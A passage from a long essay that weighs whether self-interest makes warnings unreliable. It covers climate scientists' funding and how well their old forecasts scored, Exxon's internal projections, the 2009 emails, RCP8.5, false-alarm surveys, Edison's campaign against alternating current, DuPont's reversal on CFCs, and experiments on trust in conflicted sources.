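The NSF normally limits the pay that a senior researcher can request from all its grants to two months' salary a year, according to Tufts University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Two Month Salary Limitation*. But Caltech's *NSF 2-Month Limitation on Salary Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the limit applies to the proposed budget, and that universities may later move money to pay someone more. For a professor whose university pays for only nine months of the year, two months' pay raises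 annual income by 22%.

Someone who mainly wanted money could earn more in another field. American atmospheric scientists earned a median of $99,070 in May 2025, according to Wagedex's *Atmospheric and Space Scientists Salary*, which draws on official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives $144,910 for petroleum engineers. This comparison counters the claim that climate scientists are getting rich, but their careers still depend on grants. Universities promote people who win them, and many junior researchers lose their jobs when a grant ends, so a researcher could slant a result to keep even a modest salary.

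It is less clear that alarm wins grants. RealClimate (2006), a website run by scientists, replied to Lindzen that the most worried researchers were asking for money for clean energy, which would go to engineers. It also argued that continued uncertainty attracts research money. If so, a scientist motivated by money would do best to call the danger serious but poorly understood, which is roughly what many scientists in many fields say in grant applications.

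Lindzen conceded in 1992 that funding for existing climate research had, as far as he could tell, gone down, because the number of people claiming to work on climate had grown faster than the money. The Newell case is hard to interpret because the account comes from a sympathetic colleague and the NSF turns down most proposals, so some dissenters would lose grants even if reviewers were perfectly fair. A proper test would compare the success rates of dissenters with those of other applicants with similar records. Spencer and Christy used government money for decades to maintain a satellite temperature record that sceptics often cite.

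### Scoring the old forecasts

Lindzen wrote in 2008 that climate models had shown "minimal skill in explaining or predicting climate". Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested the claim about prediction in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They searched for every paper up to the early 1990s that projected both global temperatures and carbon dioxide levels, and added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. This gave them 17 projections from 1970 to 2001. They included everything that met their criteria, which kept them from choosing only the successes.

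They compared each projection with five records of observed temperature, from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection, whichever came first. A projection counted as consistent with the observations if the 95% range for the difference between the two trends included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent. Four of the others showed too much warming and three too little.

A forecast of warming can fail in two ways. The modeller may misjudge how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or may guess wrongly how much gas people will emit. The second mistake concerns economics and politics, so Hausfather and colleagues also scored the projections in a way that removes most of it. They used radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by factors such as greenhouse gases, which scientists measure in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about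 3.7 watts. The formula is

implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade because its maker expected forcing to rise by 0.6 watts per square metre per decade, but forcing rose by only 0.4 watts and the world warmed by 0.2°C. The temperature forecast was 50% too high because the maker guessed wrong about emissions. The model's physics was still right, since both the model and the real climate warmed by 1.85°C per doubling of CO2.

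With this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The correction did not help every projection, which weakens the suspicion that it was a convenient adjustment. One projection from 1970 passed the simple test but failed the corrected one. The correction also deals with the prevention paradox. Hansen's 1988 projections overestimated several gases, including halocarbons, which governments restricted to protect the ozone layer, so scoring only his temperatures would penalise him partly for the success of that policy.

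Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect forecast gets 1, and one that does no better than predicting no change gets 0. A forecast that misses the observed warming by 30% in either direction scores about 0.7. The table shows some of the best and worst scores.

| Projection | Warming compared with observations | Score for temperature | Score after correcting for forcing |
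|---|---|---|---|
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | Too little | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Broecker, 1975 | Consistent | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1981, scenario 1 | Consistent | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario A | Too much | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario B | Too much | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, scenario C | Too little | 0.66 | 0.28 |
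| IPCC, 1990 | Consistent | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The average score was 0.69 by either method, so a typical projection missed by roughly 31% of the observed change. That is accurate enough to be useful over several decades, but far from perfect. The projection with the lowest temperature score predicted far too little warming. The early forecasts are more impressive than their scores suggest, because scientists in the 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades, so the forecasts were not simply extending a trend.

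Critics most often attack scenario B, which Hansen called perhaps the most plausible of his three. It overestimated warming by about 54%. Its forcing rose 27% faster than the real forcing, and correcting for that leaves about 21% too much warming (1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21). The remaining error is within the uncertainty, but emissions don't explain all of the original error. The senators who heard Hansen's warning were considering temperatures rather than forcing, so scenario B was clearly too high as a public forecast.

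Some of the successes also involved luck. Several models from the 1970s overstated how quickly the air would warm, because they ignored the time the oceans take to absorb heat. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two mistakes partly cancelled out.

Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's four authors, runs the NASA institute that Hansen used to direct, and helped found RealClimate. He had a reason to want the models to do well. But the study had no dedicated funding, and according to RealClimate the data and code are public, so a critic can repeat the calculation.

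Lindzen wrote in 1992 that the past record best fitted a warming of about 1.3°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. The gas rose from about 355 parts per million that year to 405 in 2017, which is 19% of a doubling. By a rough calculation, his figure implies about 0.25°C of warming over that period, or somewhat more with other gases included. The world warmed by about half a degree, much more than anyone relying on his figure would have expected. However, Lindzen did not offer 1.3°C as a forecast, and he doubted that anyone could tell the past warming from natural variation.

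### The oil company's forecasts

If public funding leads scientists to make alarming forecasts, scientists working for an oil company should have made calmer ones. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked this in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They reviewed 32 internal company documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers, and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003.

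The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, which matched those of academic and government scientists within the margin of error. Ten of the 16 (63%) were consistent with later temperatures, and four of the six that failed had projected too little warming. Some were high and low versions of the same forecast, and counting each set once gives ten out of 12 (83%). The average skill score was 67%, close to the 69% that Hausfather and colleagues had found for the academic and government projections.

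The company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote publicly in 2000 that scientists did not yet understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions", although the company's own researchers had been reporting such predictions to managers for more than 20 years.

Exxon's internal forecasts resemble statements against interest, since they implied that the company's main product was dangerous. The resemblance is not exact, because a memo does a company little harm as long as it stays confidential. The forecasts do show what managers were told when nobody was trying to persuade the public. The company's climate researchers may also have wanted to keep their own programme going, which would give them the academics' motive on a smaller scale.

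The forecasts also weren't fully independent of academic science. Four of the 16 came from outside sources, and Exxon's scientists made 11 others with university colleagues. Only one, from the early 1980s, seems to have come entirely from within the company. It scored 82%, though it narrowly failed the consistency test.

Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell those companies' shares. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for part of the work. Their interest might affect how harshly they describe Exxon's conduct, but it can't have affected forecasts that the company filed away in 1982.

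### A sceptic checks the thermometers

All these scores depend on the temperature records, which critics also distrusted. Weather stations may read too warm as cities grow around them, and scientists adjust old readings to allow for changes in instruments. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, took these objections seriously and set up the Berkeley Earth project in 2010 to reanalyze the records from scratch. Its early donors included a foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist who had paid for much of the opposition to climate policy.

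Muller's team used new statistical methods and data from more than 36,000 stations, several times as many as earlier groups had used. In 2011 it reported that land temperatures had risen by about 1°C since the 1950s, in close agreement with the existing records. City heat made almost no difference to the global trend. Muller called himself "a converted skeptic" in the *New York Times* the next year and wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause of the warming.

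This conclusion was awkward for Muller, who had publicly doubted the earlier work, and for at least one of his donors. The check on the thermometers was stronger than his argument about the cause, which rested mainly on how well a curve of carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions fitted the temperatures. Judith Curry, a climate scientist on his team, did not accept that argument. Muller remained sceptical about much else, writing in the same article that many of the effects people blamed on climate change were "speculative, exaggerated or just plain wrong".

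### The emails of 2009

In November 2009 someone published more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England, which maintained one of the main temperature records. In a 1999 email, Phil Jones, who later became the unit's director, wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which scientists use for periods before thermometers. Some rings stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960 and wrongly indicated cooling, so Jones replaced that part of the tree-ring curve with measured temperatures. Many people thought he meant a decline in global temperature.

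A British parliamentary committee, two panels appointed by the university and several American bodies investigated. The longest British inquiry, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, concluded in July 2010 that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. His team also built its own temperature curve from public weather data within two days, and it resembled the unit's.

Russell's team did call the tree-ring graph misleading, because its caption did not explain the splice, and said the scientists had not been open enough. Jones had asked colleagues to delete emails that someone had requested under freedom of information law. Critics reasonably objected that the university had chosen its own investigators. That makes the repeated temperature calculation the most useful part of the report, since it doesn't depend on trusting anyone's judgment of character.

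The emails, like the Asilomar letters, were private. They show scientists who were defensive and sometimes contemptuous of their critics but evidently believed in the warming they described. The inquiries did not examine whether the prospect of grants had influenced them.

### Where the critics have a case

The IPCC's 2007 report stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. No scientific study supported this. The claim came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a magazine article. Large glaciers could not melt nearly that fast, and the IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010, after glacier specialists had pointed it out. The date appeared in the volume on the effects of climate change, but not in the one on the physical science.

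Lindzen gives a subtler example from the same report. Its summary warned that warming would expose hundreds of millions of people to greater water shortages. He says the underlying study also showed that the total number of people at risk would fall, by as many as 2.1 billion by the 2080s in one scenario. The warning could still be true, because more rain in one country doesn't help people in another. But readers who saw only the warning would be misled about the overall result.

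The critics' best-supported complaint is about a scenario called RCP8.5, in which forcing reaches 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. It assumes enormous growth in coal use. Its designers meant it as a high extreme, but many researchers used it to study the effects of climate change and often described it as "business as usual". Two persistent critics, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie, argued that this practice had distorted a large body of research.

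Some mainstream scientists came to agree. In a 2020 article in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked colleagues to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the likely outcome. They estimated that it would lead to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 3°C under the policies of the time. The scientists who design scenarios for the next international round of climate modelling have now dropped emissions that high, judging them implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions trends. In a May 2025 order on scientific standards, the White House had already criticised the use of RCP8.5.

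Researchers had some innocent reasons for using RCP8.5. A large change is easier to detect in a model, and using the same scenario makes studies comparable. Even so, a study that used it was more likely to produce a striking number, and for years few reviewers objected. This episode fits well with Lindzen's account of errors that people are slow to look for.

In 2023 Patrick Brown, a climate scientist, accused himself of similar selection. He had led a study in *Nature* estimating that warming had made extremely fast wildfire growth in California 25% more frequent on average. Six days after it came out, he wrote that he had left out other causes, such as poor forest management, because they would "dilute the story" that leading journals wanted to tell. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2023) quotes his explanation that he had been a new assistant professor who needed respect, future funding and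 a successful career. He did not say the result was false, and he wrote that the influence of climate change was "very real".

The published reviews of Brown's paper do not fit his account well. Two of the three reviewers advised against publishing the first version. One of them listed the missing factors, including vegetation and fire management, and Brown's team replied that including everything would be very difficult. *Nature*'s editor, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal had no preferred narrative and named three recent papers that did not fit the narrative Brown described. Brown answered that such papers were possible but much harder to publish. The strongest objection came from his co-author Steven Davis, who said nobody knows whether a broader paper would have been rejected.

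Brown's confession damaged his standing with the journal and many colleagues, which is some reason to think he meant it. But he had already left his university post for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that often criticises mainstream environmentalism, so he risked less than he once would have. His confession is good evidence of what one ambitious researcher believed editors wanted, but much weaker evidence of their actual preferences.

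### The Energy Department's review

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a critical review of climate science by five authors, including Spencer, Christy and Curry. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, who had run an oil and gas services company, had chosen all five. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that models tend to exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term increase, and that drastic emissions cuts could do more harm than good.

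More than 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied in September with a document of over 400 pages. They accused the five of choosing convenient data and misrepresenting studies, sometimes over the objections of the researchers who had done them. The department soon disbanded the group, and a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law on advisory committees when it set the group up.

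The review was right that several of the newest models respond too strongly to carbon dioxide, though the IPCC had already given them less weight in its 2021 report. Most models also overestimate warming high in the tropical atmosphere, which Lindzen and Christy had emphasised for years. The older forecasts accurately predicted average surface temperature, but that does not guarantee that a newer, more complicated model will do as well, or that any model gets everything else right.

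### Warming and its effects

Forecasts of harm are much harder to score than forecasts of temperature. The number of people who die in a heatwave depends on the heat, but also on how many residents are old, how many have air conditioning and whether the city sent anyone to check on them. The prevention paradox also affects forecasts of harm, but hardly affects forecasts of temperature.

The choice of scenario also matters more. Brown's team projected that by the end of the century extreme fire growth would be 59% more frequent than before industrialisation if future warming is low, and 172% more frequent if it is very high. A reporter who mentions only the second figure gives a very different impression of the study from one who mentions both.

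Scientists have sometimes erred in the other direction. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that professional norms of caution lead climate scientists to understate climate change. In one of their examples, the IPCC's 2001 projections implied that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while satellites measured about 3.3. Scientists had also hesitated to include rapid polar ice loss because they could not model it well.

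Brysse and colleagues, like Lindzen, chose their examples to illustrate an argument, and Brysse's co-author Michael Oppenheimer had spent years at an environmental campaign group. Hausfather and colleagues found that the temperature projections were not systematically too high or too low. Researchers probably lean toward caution in some parts of the field and toward drama in others, with drama more common in studies of effects, where they can choose among more scenarios and outcomes.

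### Why accuracy does not settle motive

Comparing the forecasts with measured temperatures refutes the claim that climate scientists as a group exaggerated the coming warming, but it can't show why they made their forecasts. A person who hopes to gain from alarm has no need to exaggerate when an accurate forecast is already alarming. Two researchers might both project 0.2°C per decade, one because she is worried and the other because he wants a grant, and their forecasts would be equally accurate.

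Government scientists, Exxon's researchers and a sceptical physicist with money from the Koch foundation reached similar conclusions about warming. This is some evidence against the funding accusation, because their conclusions should have differed if funding had controlled them. Funding could still have influenced which questions scientists ask or which results they put in the first paragraph, where Brown and the critics of RCP8.5 found problems.

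The change in American policy since 2025 provides another, unusual test of the funding accusation, because the country's largest funder of climate research now penalises scientists for raising alarms. If funding influences scientists' findings, American estimates of warming should start to fall below those from Europe and Asia. So far many scientists have openly opposed the government that funds their work, as they did in the reply to the Energy Department. But most of them built their reputations under the old incentives, and studies that began under the new ones will take years to appear.

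## Surveys of many alarms, and two commercial warnings

The six alarms described so far are a poor sample because they are famous. People remember a warning that was publicly proved wrong, as the one about Michelangelo was, or one that came true after years of neglect. They forget most of the warnings that led to a cheap repair. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 warnings are right and 200 are wrong. If people remember half of the wrong ones but only one in 20 of the right ones, they will remember 100 wrong and 40 right. They will then think 71% of warnings are wrong, when the true figure is 20%.

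Writers add to the problem by choosing cases that support a lesson. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) followed a 2001 volume of case studies, all about dangers that governments had been slow to act on, so the cases in that first volume could not show how often warnings are wrong. The editors had invited industry representatives to suggest examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

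### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that governments may act against a suspected danger before they have proof. Critics say it leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen and Tickner looked for such mistakes in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume. They built on a journal article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

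Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had called a false positive, mostly from a handful of books. They accepted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the danger did not exist.

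| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, which damaged some mountain forests |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where they ignored radioactive waste |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which may cause cancer but prevent botulism |
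| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Only 4.5% of the cases met the definition. In the most harmful of them, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill in January 1976 with a flu strain resembling the one that killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. One soldier died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

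About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. Some 160 million Americans had gone without the vaccine, so the prevention paradox cannot explain why the disease did not return. Two congressmen had hinted that vaccine makers stood to make huge profits, but the alarm had come from government health officials.

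The other accepted cases did less damage. From 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. American regulators were slow to approve irradiating food to kill germs, despite evidence that it was safe to eat. In 1971 the Agriculture Department called for extra corn planting in case a crop disease destroyed much of the harvest again. The disease returned, but in a much milder form.

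The Year 2000 problem is not among the 88 cases because Hansen and Tickner covered only health and the environment. It would also fit their definition poorly, since the fault was real, even if some of the repairs were wasteful. Global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer are on the list because critics had dismissed them as false alarms, but Hansen and Tickner classed both as real risks.

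In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that the researchers had called many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values. This could explain why they found so few false positives. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, though they are confident that the number of genuine false positives is small. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, the number of false positives would rise to 36 of 88, or 41%.

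The survey also counts mistaken regulations rather than mistaken warnings. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but it doesn't count as a false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner themselves suggest that regulators move slowly and try hard to avoid needless rules. If so, many false alarms never lead to regulation.

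The European Environment Agency, which published the survey, favours precaution. Another chapter in the same volume, *More or less precaution?*, blames "vested interests" for strong opposition to the precautionary principle. But critics of precaution supplied most of the cases and had good reason to choose strong ones, so the fact that so few held up weakens their argument.

The 88 cases are not a random sample of all warnings, so they do not show that 95% of warnings are right. Most of these alarms also seem to have come from scientists, officials and campaigners with nothing to sell, so the result provides no base rate for warnings from interested parties.

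### Edison and the rival current

In the 1880s Thomas Edison's company lit buildings with direct current, which flows one way, at about 110 volts. George Westinghouse's company used alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction. Its voltage is easy to change, so Westinghouse could keep the voltage high in the street lines and lower it near the customer.

This saved a great deal of copper. Delivering 10 kilowatts takes 100 amperes at 100 volts but only 10 at 1,000 volts. The power lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so the same wire wastes a hundredth as much at the higher voltage. According to Time magazine, direct-current stations could not economically supply customers more than half a mile away.

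High voltage could also kill. In a private letter to one of his executives, Edison predicted that "Westinghouse will kill a customer within six months" of installing a system of any size. The letter was not meant to frighten the public, so it is good evidence that he believed the danger was real.

His company, the Edison Electric Light Company, made the warning public in a pamphlet, *A warning from the Edison Electric Light Co*. Libraries date it to 1887, but it includes a letter of 28 December that year, so it probably reached most readers in 1888. The company listed five "cautions" for investors. Danger was the fourth, after patents, rivals' guarantees and the economics of each system, and took up about two of the 31 pages before the appendices. Citing a British parliamentary committee, the company put the safe limit at 250 to 300 volts. It said that alternating current made high voltage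 far more destructive, and predicted that such systems "would be legislated out of existence" if they did not fail first.

Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, took up the campaign. In July 1888, at Columbia College in New York, he gave a dog direct-current shocks of up to 1,000 volts. The dog survived, then died from 300 volts of alternating current. The comparison was unfair because the dog had already received several shocks. Edison's own electrician, Arthur Kennelly, accepted in a letter to the Electrical Review of 7 September 1888 that a critic's point about what people could deduce from the experiment was "undeniable".

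New York adopted electrocution for executions that year, and researchers at Edison's laboratory worked on how to do it, according to American Heritage. Opponents of alternating current could then point out that the state used it to kill criminals. Hughes (1958), in *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current*, calls the episode "a macabre chapter in the history of marketing tactics."

In a letter to the New York Times of 18 December 1888, Brown denied that he had ever been employed by Edison. Private correspondence shows that the two were working together a few months later. On 19 February 1889 Frank Hastings, the Edison company's treasurer, wrote to Brown with a list of Missouri officials who should receive a pamphlet. In March Brown asked Edison for a testimonial to help persuade Scranton, Pennsylvania, to ban alternating current above 300 volts, and Edison sent one.

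Later that month Brown asked Edison to approve $5,000 to buy Westinghouse machines for executions and test their efficiency in public. Brown said the money would help him shut down overhead alternating-current circuits in New York State and "head off investors". He proposed making another company, Thomson-Houston, appear responsible. The surviving letters do not show whether he got the money, but they leave little doubt that he was thinking about Westinghouse's sales as well as public safety.

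Electric lighting was killing people. In a letter to Edison of 22 October 1889, Brown counted 10 deaths in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. He thought accidents often went unreported and that his list covered little more than half of them. He blamed the increase on the spread of alternating current, but the number of electric lights was also growing. If it had grown 4.2-fold between 1886 and 1888, the risk per light would not have changed. Brown also listed 18 deaths reported to him since July 1889, though he dated one of them to 1881. He attributed ten to alternating current and most of the others to different systems, such as arc lighting.

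The commercial interest shows most clearly in the proposed remedy, a limit of 300 volts, which would have left Edison's 110-volt system alone and removed most of Westinghouse's advantage. Delivering 10 kilowatts at 300 volts instead of 1,000 takes 3.3 times as much current and wastes about 11 times as much power in the same wire. Better insulation would have reduced the danger without taking away that advantage. High voltage could kill, as the company warned, but engineers eventually made alternating current safe enough to become the normal supply in homes, without legislators having to get rid of high voltage.

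### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard coolants in refrigerators and the propellants in many spray cans. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and release chlorine there. A single chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The American company DuPont dominated the CFC market, with about a quarter of the world's production capacity.

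DuPont at first warned against regulating CFCs. It said that industries relying on them contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. According to *Du Pont*, a case study hostile to the company, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman in 1975 calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". The company also promised to stop production if credible research found a serious threat. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) trace how its position changed in *There's Money in the Air*.

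| Date | What scientists had found | What DuPont did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | A plausible theory, with little direct evidence | Asked for two or three years' delay while research continued |
| Early 1980s | New estimates cut the expected ozone loss to 2–4% | Stopped funding its research on substitutes |
| 1985–86 | A hole in the ozone over Antarctica, of disputed cause | Called for worldwide limits in September 1986 |
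| September 1987 | The hole's cause was still uncertain | Supported the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve production by 2000 |
| March 1988 | Ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere | Announced within a week that it would phase out CFCs |

DuPont had good commercial reasons to change sides. American demand for CFCs had collapsed in the 1970s when manufacturers and regulators turned against their use in spray cans, which left the industry with too many factories and thin profits. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. They were also harder to make, so fewer companies could compete. But customers would not pay more while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs.

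DuPont had already been preparing for this market. Dialogue Earth reports that it patented a process for making a leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the Montreal Protocol. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of an opportunity for "a billion-pound market", probably meaning the weight of chemicals sold.

In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, the DuPont executive Glas presented the company's support for the treaty as a response to recent scientific advances. Another executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes.

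The science alone does not explain the change in 1986. DuPont said publicly that September that it still saw no immediate danger from current emissions and that large uncertainties remained. It did have new reasons for concern, since CFC use was growing again and all the computer models predicted significant ozone loss if rapid growth continued. Two of its scientists had reached a similar conclusion in an internal review that began in June.

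Profit doesn't fully explain the timing either. DuPont already knew of possible substitutes in 1980, when American regulators proposed wider restrictions, yet it helped organise the opposition instead of treating a ban as a business opportunity.

The threat that the United States would regulate CFCs on its own is part of the missing explanation. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the environmental group had sued the government and won a settlement that required a decision on American CFC production. Without a treaty, American companies might have faced limits that their foreign rivals escaped. NRDC has an interest in taking credit, but Maxwell and Briscoe also found that a DuPont manager and the head of the industry's lobby group thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless companies acted. The ozone hole probably made regulation hard to avoid, and companies were probably more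 willing to accept it because they hoped to sell substitutes.

DuPont's gains were smaller than it had hoped. Congress taxed the extra profits from the remaining CFCs, and electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards. Congress also restricted HCFCs, CFC substitutes that still did some damage to ozone. DuPont had advised legislators to be "sceptical" of claims that other technologies could replace them in the near term.

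Edison's company and DuPont both supported restrictions that would help their sales, and the dangers they warned about, from high-voltage wires and CFCs, were real. A buyer or legislator who dismissed the warnings because of the companies' motives would have been wrong about those dangers, but one who trusted the companies completely might have banned a better electrical system or delayed limits on HCFCs.

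DuPont spun off its coolant business as Chemours in 2015, and the new company had the same interest in which remedy was chosen. The Intercept (2018) reports that the chief executive of Chemours met the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency in May 2017 to discuss the company's newest coolants, in which it had invested hundreds of millions of dollars. Chemours wanted the agency to help promote them and hold off more environmentally friendly alternatives.

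## Experiments on how people judge interested warners and false alarms

A legislator who heard DuPont call for limits on CFCs had to decide how much to discount the warning because of the company's interest. Psychologists and economists have studied similar decisions in experiments, where they can vary the speaker's interest and keep everything else the same.

### Speakers who take the unexpected side

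Speakers tend to be more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this with statements from a supposed criminal. He was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, according to a chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg Quarterly.

In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at the reasons. Their participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of strict controls. Some participants learned that he had worked with environmental groups, and others that he had worked with industry. His audience was either the company's workers or a group of environmentalists and business owners who depended on tourism. Wood (1978) reports in *Generality of the causal inference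 mediation of opinion change* that people found the speech more convincing when it did not fit the lawyer's background or his audience.

Participants also distinguished between two kinds of bias, and found the lawyer less persuasive when they suspected either. When the speech fitted his background, they thought he was sincere but had a one-sided view of the facts, which is close to a diagnosis of motivated reasoning. When it fitted his audience, they thought he was saying what the crowd wanted to hear, which is close to a diagnosis of strategic alarm.

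Wood's follow-up experiment, her master's thesis, produced a weaker result. She had 288 female students read an interview with a fictional student called Jim, who always took the opposite view to theirs on restricting pornography on campus. Some had first read that Jim strongly supported free speech, some that he opposed unlimited free speech, and some knew nothing about him. Jim changed more minds when his position was unexpected, but the evidence was marginal. If his background made no difference, variation between the groups as large as Wood found would occur about 8% of the time. She reports the opposite direction in one sentence, apparently by mistake, since her discussion gives the direction described here.

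Jim was not clearly more or less persuasive with either background than with none, so the experiment does not show whether an unexpected position makes a speaker more persuasive or a predictable one makes him less so. Wood also notes that some earlier studies did not find the effect.

Wood's students remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he took the unexpected side. She suggests that once they decided he was unbiased, they felt less need to study what he said. The topic, pornography on campus, was not very important to them, and an earlier experiment on topics that mattered more to students had found the opposite. But if she is right, a statement against interest can make people check the evidence less carefully. The biologists who asked for a pause in their own experiments in 1974 may have benefited from this, since the danger they described turned out to be very small.

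*‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a British study of how health professionals declare their interests, describes an American experiment in which a doctor disclosed that a test would earn a fee but advised the patient not to have it. The disclosure increased trust. In other scenarios, mostly about financial advice, people who learned of a conflict became too distrustful. Their trust fell even when the advice was good and the adviser's interest matched the client's.

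### When a known interest changes minds

Whether people react to a conflict of interest depends partly on who they are and what they are judging. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017) reports that in earlier experiments, people rated research as lower in quality and trusted the researchers less when they learned that industry had paid for it. But such conflicts do not seem to make patients much less likely to join a clinical trial.

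Experts may not react at all to disclosed conflicts of interest. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, randomly choosing which reviewers would see the authors' full declarations of interest. On a scale from 1 to 5, overall quality scores averaged 2.74 with the declarations and 2.70 without them. Even papers whose authors had conflicts scored slightly higher when reviewers knew about the conflicts, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The reviewers had said that conflicts mattered and that disclosure would affect their ratings. They may have judged the papers on their merits, or failed to allow for a bias that the papers did not reveal.

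Listeners' own opinions also affect how they judge a scientist with a personal stake. *When research is me-search* (2021) describes an experiment about a fictional scientist, Dr Lohr, who studied veganism and in one version had a personal connection to it. On average, the connection did not change how much people trusted Dr Lohr, but it raised trust among people who liked veganism and lowered it among people who disliked it. Similarly, people who already reject climate scientists' warnings may be the quickest to see the scientists' grants as corrupting.

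Suspicion can help people notice a bad argument. Suppose 150 of 200 patients who take a pill recover, compared with 45 of 50 who do not. The recovery rate is lower among those who took the pill, at 75% against 90%, but a seller could still point out that far more of them recovered. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Beware of vested interests*, gave people a table of this kind that contradicted the claim it was supposed to support. Participants interpreted the table better when a lobbyist was arguing for his own company's product than when he was arguing against it. The study did not find the same improvement with another interested source, so knowing about an interest does not reliably make people more careful.

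Any discount that people apply to an interested warner may also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students articles that they attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The students at first discounted the articles from untrustworthy sources, but later they tended to separate the content from its source, and their scepticism faded. In the Michelangelo scare, some news reports separated the two much faster by giving the figure of five million infected computers without mentioning John McAfee.

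A source's credibility usually has a modest effect on opinion. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites an analysis of many experiments in which a credible source moved opinions 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations further than a less credible one. If opinion changes follow a bell curve, the median person in the group with the credible source moved further than about 65% of the other group, compared with 50% if credibility had no effect.

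### Advisers who admit their interest

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosing an adviser's interest helps listeners allow for the bias. Students guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jar closely, suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some guessers were told how their adviser was paid.

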